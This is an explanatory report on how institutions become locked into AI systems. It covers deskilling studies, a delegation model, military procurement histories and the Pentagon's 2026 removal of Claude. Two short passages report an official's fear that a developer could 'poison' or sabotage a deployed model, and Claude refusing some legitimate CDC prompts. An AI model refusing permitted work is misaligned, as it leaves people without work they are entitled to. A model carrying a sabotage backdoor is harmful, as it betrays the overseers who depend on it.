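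Two later studies did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used one, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

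| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after the tool was removed than before it was introduced, but the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of a 31% fall, but it is consistent with a smaller one. The figures for the less experienced group are less informative because those doctors were still learning. On average they were 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

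Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so the loss may fade once the tool is gone. That would help an agency that wants to withdraw its model. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) weakens this explanation. At one Japanese centre, only half the rooms had an AI tool, so doctors there also worked both with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

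The colonoscopy evidence seems to show that skill can suffer under some conditions, but not that it usually does. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) rated the Polish result as a signal from a single study, too weak to show how large or lasting the effect is. The Norwegian trial, which Sánchez's rating did not take into account, gives further reason for caution.

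Colonoscopy may also understate how much skill people lose by relying on AI, because a doctor with an AI tool still steers the camera and watches the screen, and so gets some practice in every examination. A referee who signs a finished draft may get much less practice. The referee's situation is closer to that of a group of accountants whom the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied in 2018. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, they had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

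Newer staff may never learn the skill. Scientific American also describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a human reviewer of AI output needs most. The trial covers only one task and one quiz, so it can't show what happens over a career, but it suggests that an agency should worry about the referees it hires after the model arrives as well as its existing ones.

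### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of how this kind of dependence might develop. Human capability, *H*, runs from 0 to 1. Delegation, *D*, is the share of the work that people hand to AI. Capability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning, at a rate set by *α*. People learn only from the work they still do, 1 − *D*, and they learn faster if they already know something. The small number *ε* lets someone with no skill at all start again through training. The second part is forgetting, at a rate set by *β*, and it grows as people delegate more. Delegation follows a second equation:

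d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

*K* is the AI's capability, and *D̄* is how much other people delegate. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*K* > *H*) and when those around them delegate more, with *γ* and *δ* setting the strength of each effect. The two equations form a feedback loop. Someone who delegates more forgets more, so the AI looks better by comparison, and they delegate more again.

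The researchers simulated 100 people under these rules. While *K* stayed below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.594 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90, and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, because a modest improvement in the AI leads to a collapse in what people can do without it. They put the threshold near 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions.

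Recovery is slow in the model because people need some skill to learn more. With *ε* at 0.01, someone who stops using AI after losing all capability starts out learning about 25 times more slowly than someone at half of full capability. Park and colleagues describe the loss as practically irreversible and say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. These claims seem too strong, because in their equation capability always rises once delegation stops, slowly at first and then faster. In their test, recovery took about 78 time units in the model when *ε* was 0.01 and 28 when it was 0.25. An institution that keeps its teachers and manuals would be closer to the shorter time.

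The researchers also tried reserving some tasks for people to do without AI. With *K* at 0.9, reserving 20% of tasks raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305. This is 92% more, as they report, but still less than a third of full capability. Capability rose above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, only when they reserved 40%.

These results come from a model, not from observation. Park and colleagues write that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Even the rates are uncertain. The rate for medicine comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, so the model can't count as separate support for that study, and the Norwegian and Japanese results would give a much lower rate. The model also fits school mathematics scores in 15 countries well, but scores and internet use can move together for many reasons. An agency could reasonably take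 from the model that early losses may be easier to repair than late ones, but it would be unwise to plan around the figure of 0.85.

### Moral skill

Finding an adenoma takes perception, but a referee also has to make moral judgements. For example, a claimant may say she missed an interview because she was afraid of meeting a former partner there. The referee has to decide whether to believe her, whether fear is a good enough reason, and how to ask about it without making things worse.

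The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), argues that people can lose this kind of ability through disuse. She starts from Aristotle's view that good judgement is a practical skill, which people learn by repeatedly acting in real situations and seeing what follows, rather than from a rulebook. If machines take over those situations, fewer people will develop the skill, much as factory machinery left fewer workers with a craft. Vallor's cases include automated weapons and robots that care for the sick or elderly. She doesn't think the loss is inevitable, and says that technology could also be used to strengthen moral skill.

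One objection is that the old process may not have taught referees much, since an overloaded referee may have been practising haste more than judgement. If the model takes over the routine appeals, the same referee could spend an hour with the frightened claimant instead of ten minutes. That depends on how the agency uses the time saved, and in the example above it used the time to manage with six fewer referees. Park and colleagues examined a similar possibility in a two-skill version of their model. Putting the time saved on one skill into the other raised total capability slightly, but only while the AI was good at only one of the two.

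If Vallor is right, an agency that plans to replace its system with something more ethical may lose the people it needs to do so. It needs people with moral judgement to decide appeals if it withdraws the model, and just as much to recognise that a new method is fairer. Without them, it could have excellent software for switching between models but nobody who can tell which one treats claimants better.

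### Measured and inferred

Loss of skill is the only one of these mechanisms that researchers have measured directly in people using AI, and the results conflict. The evidence on the accountants also comes from observation, but of people using older software. Nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling. Researchers could, for example, ask referees to decide similar difficult appeals unaided before the model is introduced and again two years later, then have a panel judge their reasons without knowing when they were given.

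Arthur proved that increasing returns can produce lock-in under his assumptions, but economists still disagree about how often lock-in has happened in real markets. Applying his result to AI tools for public agencies is an inference. The accounts given here of software, doctrine and institutional dependence are also inferences, based on how organisations ordinarily work and on invented figures for one imaginary agency. If these accounts are right, replacing a system will take longer and cost more the longer it has been in use. Testing this would require records of how much time and money institutions spent when they had to remove a system they depended on.

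## What does military procurement history show?

Armed forces have unusually good records of what it takes to stop using a system, because auditors, legislators and boards of inquiry make them explain what went wrong. In three American cases, an early choice became hard to undo because of infrastructure (the Navy's reactors), doctrine (the Patriot missile system) or contracts (the F-35 fighter). In a fourth, the United States gave up chemical weapons and then took decades to destroy them.

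All four cases are famous because they went badly. They can show how an institution gets stuck but not how often, because nobody investigates systems that were replaced on time. They also come from a single country with a very large budget. Any claim about what a different early decision would have changed is a judgement, because nobody can test it.

### From submarines to power stations

In the late 1940s the US Navy wanted a submarine that could stay under water for weeks. A nuclear reactor could power one because it needs no air, but it had to fit inside a hull and run reliably with a crew living next to it. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the programme, backed the pressurised water reactor, in which ordinary water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. It is the most common kind of light-water reactor. ("Light" water is ordinary water, while some other designs use heavy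 water.) The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea with one in 1955.

The Navy's team had a working submarine reactor, which the Navy had not required to produce cheap electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear development, wanted a civilian power station and gave the team the job of designing and building one at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, as the Naval Submarine League recounts. The station began supplying the grid in December 1957. Its reactor was larger than the submarine's and had a different core, but it drew on the team's experience with pressurised water.

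In his 1990 article *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan uses this history to illustrate the theory behind Arthur's model of increasing returns. He treats light water as inferior to other technologies and attributes its dominance largely to the Navy's early adoption and heavy development of it. By the time rival designs were ready for the market, manufacturers had sold light-water plants, utilities had learned to run them, and regulators had learned to license them. A utility that preferred another design would have had to pay for much of that learning again.

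Nobody knows what leaving light water would have cost, because the industry as a whole never left. It is also hard to prove that light water was the worse choice. Britain chose an advanced gas-cooled design in 1965, but the first station it ordered, Dungeness B, did not generate power until 1983. A supporter of gas cooling could reply that any design would struggle without the Navy's money. We can't settle this from the history, because no rival had an equal start.

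The Navy kept an alternative open. Its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which gave trouble, and by 1960 the Navy had replaced it with a pressurised water reactor. It could switch because only one boat used sodium and the other design already worked. The Atomic Energy Commission also paid for small civilian plants of several kinds, but none was as well developed as the light water reactor when utilities began ordering light water plants in bulk in the 1960s. Developing one rival to the same standard first would have been expensive, but it would have given utilities a real choice.

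### Patriot and the habit of trusting it

Patriot is a US Army system of radars and missiles for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. Days later Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

The Army had not originally meant crews to rely on Patriot this much. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower,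 where the sky is crowded and it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step. The Army came home confident, although critics dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped. It kept using the automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, to no effect. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes developers and users edging into the situation "by degrees". The crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the Army did not redesign its training, staffing or procedures to match.

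The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. Their rules allowed this, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

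The inquiry found several other causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, but the inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq had. If the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute, while Hawley's 2007 report put it at less than ten seconds.

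A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, pointed to a mismatch between Patriot's largely automatic procedures and the war. The procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were aircraft from their own side. The error rate looks excellent if measured per sortie, at about one in 20,000.

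The first attempted fix contributed to the second loss. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had units put their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode this made the first available launcher fire. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

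The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller authorised it. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Crews could not easily return to older methods either. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

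Repair was slow. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. When the Army tested an upgrade in 2006, crews still shot at friendly aircraft too often. Hawley reviewed 20 years of evaluations and found that many of the same problems had started to appear in earlier tests. Evaluators had labelled them training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed. By 2017 the Army had added oversight and accepted that the system could be wrong, but it had not substantially lengthened training.

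Hawley is not a neutral witness, because the shootdowns vindicated the 1992 warning. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had trained crews to trust the system, though neither blamed doctrine alone. The board's first complaint was about the electronic identification equipment, which had performed badly in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Collingridge worried that people learn about faults too late, but the Army knew about this one and didn't act.

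Early on, Patriot's designers could have limited the automatic mode to ballistic missiles and left all other firing decisions to a person. That might have saved the Tornado, but not the F-18, which the system misclassified as a ballistic missile. Hawley instead recommends designing in more points where operators can influence the firing sequence. This is much easier at the start, because the Pentagon does most of its serious testing when a design is nearly complete. Hawley calls this process an "irreversible waterfall" and compares Patriot with an American air traffic control system that cost more than $3.5 billion before it was cancelled in the 1990s.

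### The F-35 and its missing manuals

In 2001, Lockheed Martin beat Boeing to the contract for the F-35, a fighter used by the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. The Pentagon at the time liked the idea of a weapon's builder also looking after it for its whole life, so the government did not secure much of the technical data it would need to do that work itself. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that this approach had created a "perpetual monopoly".

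Technical data includes drawings, specifications and repair instructions. Data rights are the legal permission to use them or pass them on. The government needs both, because a drawing is little help if the Air Force may not show it to another repair company. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compares lacking them to trying to do a major car repair without a manual. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that weapon programmes don't always plan properly for the data rights they need. MeriTalk reported that none of the five programmes in the audit fully met Pentagon policy on planning for intellectual property.

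The US has more than 800 F-35s and plans to buy about 1,700 more. GAO puts the lifetime cost of supporting the American aircraft at $1.6 trillion. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that an aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, while support costs rose. Missing data is only one of the programme's problems. GAO also worries about industrial capacity and whether the services can afford the repairs they need, so the fall isn't a measure of lock-in.

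But the military lacks data it needs to fix the jets on its own, which makes it harder for the government to respond. The programme office's new plan to improve support leaves this problem unsolved because the data belongs to the contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. The government also can't rely on its payments to get better service. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that the programme risks rewarding work that doesn't help it meet its goals. The Pentagon had implemented 14 of the 46 recommendations on F-35 support that GAO had made since 2014.

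In a recommendation that is still open, GAO called on the Pentagon to decide whether the government or the contractor should lead each part of the support work. GAO also called on it to determine what data the Navy and Air Force would need for any change, and what that data would cost. In March 2026, 25 years after the Pentagon chose the aircraft, GAO listed the recommendation as only partly addressed. The Pentagon had still not finished working out what it would cost to take over the aircraft's upkeep.

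The government's bargaining position was strongest in 2001, while Boeing was still competing. It could have asked both companies to price the data then, even if only as an option to buy later. It would then have known what the data cost before it depended on a single supplier, though some of the data would have gone out of date and the bids might have been higher. A benefits agency could do the same by asking bidders to price the export of its records, test cases and prompts before it signs a contract.

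### Chemical weapons

The United States built up more than 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agents, largely to deter enemies who had their own. In 1969 President Nixon renounced using lethal chemical weapons first but kept the stockpile for retaliation. In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy it by 1994, partly to make way for a newer type of chemical weapon. The US rejected chemical weapons as such only in the early 1990s, when the first President Bush committed the country not to use them even in retaliation and the US signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them.

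The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. The US missed the 2007 deadline, got a five-year extension, and still had about a tenth of its stockpile left when the extension ran out. It destroyed its last chemical munition in July 2023. Early official estimates put the cost below $2 billion. The final cost was around $40 billion, though inflation accounts for some of the difference.

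By then the military had no use for the weapons. They were hard to dispose of because their designers had built them to be fired, not taken apart. An M55 rocket, for example, held nerve agent, explosive and propellant in one tube, and some of the rockets leaked. The Army had dumped older munitions at sea until 1970. It later chose incineration, but many people living near the depots feared the smoke. Congress also banned moving the weapons across state lines, so the Army couldn't take them all to one remote plant.

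In 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to look for alternatives to burning the weapons, and the last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, used chemical neutralisation instead. They could adopt a method that arrived after the programme had begun because the Army had not yet built incinerators there. Some of the delay therefore made it possible to destroy the weapons in a way that the sites' neighbours were more willing to accept, and it would be unfair to count all of it as failure.

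An earlier rule against introducing munitions without a tested way to dismantle them could have shortened the process. Designers could have met at least part of that requirement. The newer weapons that Congress wanted in 1985 kept two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing, which made them safer to store. But planning in the 1950s for how to get rid of the weapons would have meant preparing for a change of mind that few people expected.

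### Building weapons from replaceable parts

Congress's main answer to problems like the F-35's is the modular open systems approach, which means building a weapon from parts that the government can replace separately. Suppose an army buys a drone with a camera. Under an ordinary contract, the manufacturer may connect the two however it likes and keep the details to itself. Under the modular approach, the army has a specification for the connection, covering the mounting, the voltage, and the format for commands and pictures. It can give this specification to other companies, and one of them can then build a better camera and test it against the specification without knowing how the rest of the drone works.

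Publishing the interface specification is a compromise between the army and its suppliers, because a company can keep its camera's internal design secret as long as the army controls how the camera connects to the aircraft. Buying rights to the interface should also be cheaper than buying the design of the whole aircraft.

Since 2019, US law has required major weapon programmes that reach the relevant approval stages to use designs that let the government add, remove or replace major components during the weapon's life, with interfaces that follow widely used standards where suitable ones exist. This requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and Congress later extended a similar one to other programmes. The law also requires suppliers to document the interfaces, including how software passes data between components.

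Compliance is patchy. In January 2025 GAO published an audit of 20 weapon programmes, 14 of which reported using the approach to at least some extent. Others said the extra design work would take too much time or money. Most of the programmes left important elements out of their planning, and none formally analysed the costs and benefits. The Pentagon has therefore been paying for preparation without the comparison that the agency made in the two-period example, so it can't tell where it is buying too much or too little.

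An interface also determines in advance which changes will be easy. The army in the example can buy a better camera, but if it decides the drone should carry a radar instead, the camera connection may be useless. An appeals agency with a standard connection for draft rulings could change the model that writes them, but it would still have no rooms or staff for hearings. Modular design would have helped Patriot even less. It might have made the faulty identification equipment easier to replace, but it would not have changed how the Army trained its crews.

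### How far the comparison with AI holds

Software is much easier to replace than a reactor or a fighter. An operator can copy it at almost no cost, run the old and new versions side by side, and go back if the new one fails. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives an example from Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for intelligence and targeting. An official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets Maven could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. This upgrade did not require rebuilding any aircraft. An AI model also leaves behind nothing like a leaking rocket, so the chemical weapons case is probably the weakest comparison of the four.

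Better software alone won't make the Army quick to change how it fights, since even its fitness test took 12 years to revise. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, recounts that the Army began work on the change in 2013, introduced a new test, ran into trouble with it, and settled on a revised version in June 2025.

Approval takes time as well. The Navy's unmanned Fire Scout helicopter made its first flight in 2013, a year after the contract, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to give it up. That year, a warship captain fighting Yemen's Houthis put off an AI software update that may have been quick to install, because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

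Steckler's longest example is a stopgap that lasted a decade. From 2014 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with an older drone, the Shadow, to replace scout helicopters it was retiring. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. But officers earned promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to report problems. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army kept the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and was still publishing papers supporting it after announcing its end. In this case neither the supplier nor the technology stopped the Army from abandoning the pairing.

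Approvals and habits can change faster, as they have in Ukraine. Before 2022 it took an average of one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system there, and now it can take as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Deployments are this easy to revise because drones are cheap and plentiful, and pilots can quickly switch to a different one. Steckler doesn't think such light testing would be safe for complex autonomous systems, and criticises the Pentagon for cutting the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% in 2025. Less testing makes it quicker to replace a system, but also makes it more likely that the replacement has an undetected fault.

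The Pentagon's purchases of language models have also avoided one of the mistakes it made with the F-35. In 2025 it signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, uses these contracts as an example of how a military can absorb losses that no business would accept. The spending can also be seen as paying for alternatives, which the services don't have with the F-35. But having four contracts doesn't guarantee that the Pentagon can easily drop a supplier whose model is already part of daily work, and its removal of Claude in 2026 tested this directly.

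### Organising around AI early or late

These histories bear on a current argument about whether armed forces should reorganise around AI now or wait. In *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can't Afford to Get Wrong* (2025), Morgan Plummer, a former US defence official who works for an advocacy group, warns that early decisions in defence policy "tend to harden quickly". Plummer quotes the Air Force strategist John Boyd: "what is doctrine on day one becomes dogma forever after." Plummer is also concerned about dependence on suppliers, since a handful of companies build the most advanced models and the government can only take what they offer.

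*The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) adds the example of the Pentomic Army. In the 1950s the US Army expected to fight with small nuclear weapons, so it broke up its regiments and organised each division into five battle groups that could spread out to survive. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the groups were too small for prolonged fighting. The experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the wars it might actually have to fight. In the 2000s the Army reorganised again for Future Combat Systems, a planned force of automated and unmanned units. The technology never matured, and the project cost tens of billions of dollars before it was cancelled.

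Plummer has picked failures too, so these examples can't show that early reorganisation usually fails. The Pentomic case is an example of a failed reorganisation, but it also shows that one can be reversed, because the Army abandoned the design. Plummer's complaint that AI is too unreliable for combat dates from December 2025 and will become weaker as models improve. The argument about organisation depends less on the state of the technology, because an army that reorganises around a wrong forecast has to reorganise again however good the software is.

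By contrast, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argue that whichever military adopts AI more widely will win the race between the US and China. They object to treating AI as a research project when some tools have already been shown to work. Their best example is a command-and-control programme that produced a basic working version in 18 months and was in use worldwide six months later. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Plumb ran the AI office whose demotion they criticise. Their fear of endless pilot projects was also outdated by March 2026, when Sullivan wrote that the Pentagon had given advanced AI tools to millions of personnel.

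Plummer wants the Pentagon to use AI aggressively where it already works, including logistics, intelligence analysis and administration. That covers much of what Plumb and Horowitz want to expand, so the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. They still disagree about whether an army can get most of the benefit without changing its organisation. Steckler's evidence suggests that it can't. A Pentagon programme to quickly field thousands of autonomous drones came with no new doctrine, so units received equipment without guidance on how to use it. Steckler also warns that once a major war begins, it may be too late to redesign doctrine and training. If so, the changes that would make AI most useful are also the hardest to undo.

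Official policy currently favours speed. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, as Sullivan quotes it, treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that don't use AI meaningfully may have their funding reviewed. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, points out that the military also lacks many of the checks that expose mistakes elsewhere. A judge will notice if a chatbot invents a legal citation, but secrecy and the confusion of war can hide a wrong target. A military that moves fast under these conditions may come to depend on a system before discovering its flaws.

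Urgency is a good argument against waiting for a better method, but a weaker one against preparing to leave the present system. In the two-period example, suppose the present system's benefit is 30 per period instead of 3, because a rival is arming, and the chance of a better method is still 40%. Waiting is then worth 34, unprepared adoption 60 and prepared adoption 61.8. Waiting is now much worse than adopting the system, but preparing adds 1.8, the same as before.

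Advocates of speed can reply that preparation takes time. With a benefit of 30 per period, the advantage of preparing disappears if it delays the launch by more than 6% of the first period, or about three weeks if the period is a year. A military in a hurry should therefore favour preparations that don't delay the launch. Asking competing suppliers to price their data might add little time to a negotiation that has to happen anyway, and a unit can practise working without the system after the launch.

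## What happened when the Pentagon had to remove Claude?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and gave the Pentagon six months to remove them. The Pentagon took a little over seven. Few large institutions have had to publicly withdraw an AI system that their staff relied on, so the case is a useful test of how fast that can happen. However, the Pentagon was leaving Claude because Anthropic refused to give up two ethical limits, not because it was moving to a more ethical method.

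### The only model on the classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, through Anthropic's partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a company that makes data software for the military. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most advanced available) to run on classified government networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret clearance. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon contract, one of four worth up to $200 million each, dates from July 2025.

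In February 2026, models from Google, OpenAI and xAI were still available only in unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic was therefore the only one of the Pentagon's four suppliers whose models it could use for its most sensitive work.

### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these contractual limits and could not see directly how the military used the model.

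In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

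The Pentagon said that it would stay within the law and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), officials thought that surveillance and autonomous weapons involve many grey areas, and that they could not be expected to argue over individual cases with a private company. They believed the military should follow its own standards when using tools it has bought. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later told the court that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), an advocacy institute's defence of the Pentagon, argues that military operations become less certain when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

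Both sides had a serious point. A supplier often knows better than its customer what the model can't do reliably, but an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what its armed forces may do.

The Pentagon's other argument, that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, was weaker. Michael worried publicly that a rogue developer could "poison the model" (Fortune, 2026). But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military was running it. A milder version of the worry is harder to dismiss, because training alone can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but such a refusal could be more serious if the military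 first discovered it during a battle.

### The order to leave

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2026), Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

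Anthropic refused. Just over an hour after Trump announced the government-wide ban, Hegseth announced the designation, which Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Defense One pointed out that Hegseth did not explain why a security risk could stay on classified networks for that long. The most likely reason is that the military needed it. Fortune reported that in early March the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets quickly. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

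Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Some private companies also started quickly. One investment firm said that ten of its companies with Pentagon work were already replacing Claude for defence uses, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These users had probably built less on Claude than the Pentagon had, or could tolerate a gap in service that a military at war could not.

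### What slowed the removal

Most of the evidence from inside the Pentagon comes from anonymous sources. Early in the phase-out, Reuters interviewed staff, former officials and contractors for a report carried by Air Force Times. Many of them thought Claude was better than its rivals and resented losing it, so they had some reason to stress the difficulties of removing it.

Software was one obstacle to removing Claude. Two people familiar with Palantir's Maven targeting system told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of Maven. Developers also expected to lose the AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data. People close to a real system were describing the same trouble that the imaginary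 benefits agency had with its prompts.

Some staff delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which presumably added to the work of removing it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were debating whether to switch outright or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

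People who expected a settlement to end the ban had good reason to keep their own options open. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But keeping their options open made the Pentagon slower to change course.

In some cases, staff did the work by hand instead. One official told Reuters that they were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs Claude had done, including searching large datasets. The official considered the change wasteful, but it means people could still do some of the work without AI. They may not have had time to forget how, since Claude had been on the classified networks for less than two years.

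Changing models also creates a risk that continues after the switch. Operators learn through trial and error which of a model's answers need a second look. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, worried that operators would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

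### Minutes, months or more than a year

Estimates of how long the removal would take varied widely, partly because people were timing different things. Scientific American reported that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir called it simple. But staff also had to disconnect Claude from other software piece by piece, and any replacement first had to pass strict security reviews. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

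The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security and has helped the military adopt chatbots. Saunders told Reuters on the record that recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. At that speed, a model could be out of date before it was approved. Saunders was giving a general figure, not a forecast for each system that used Claude.

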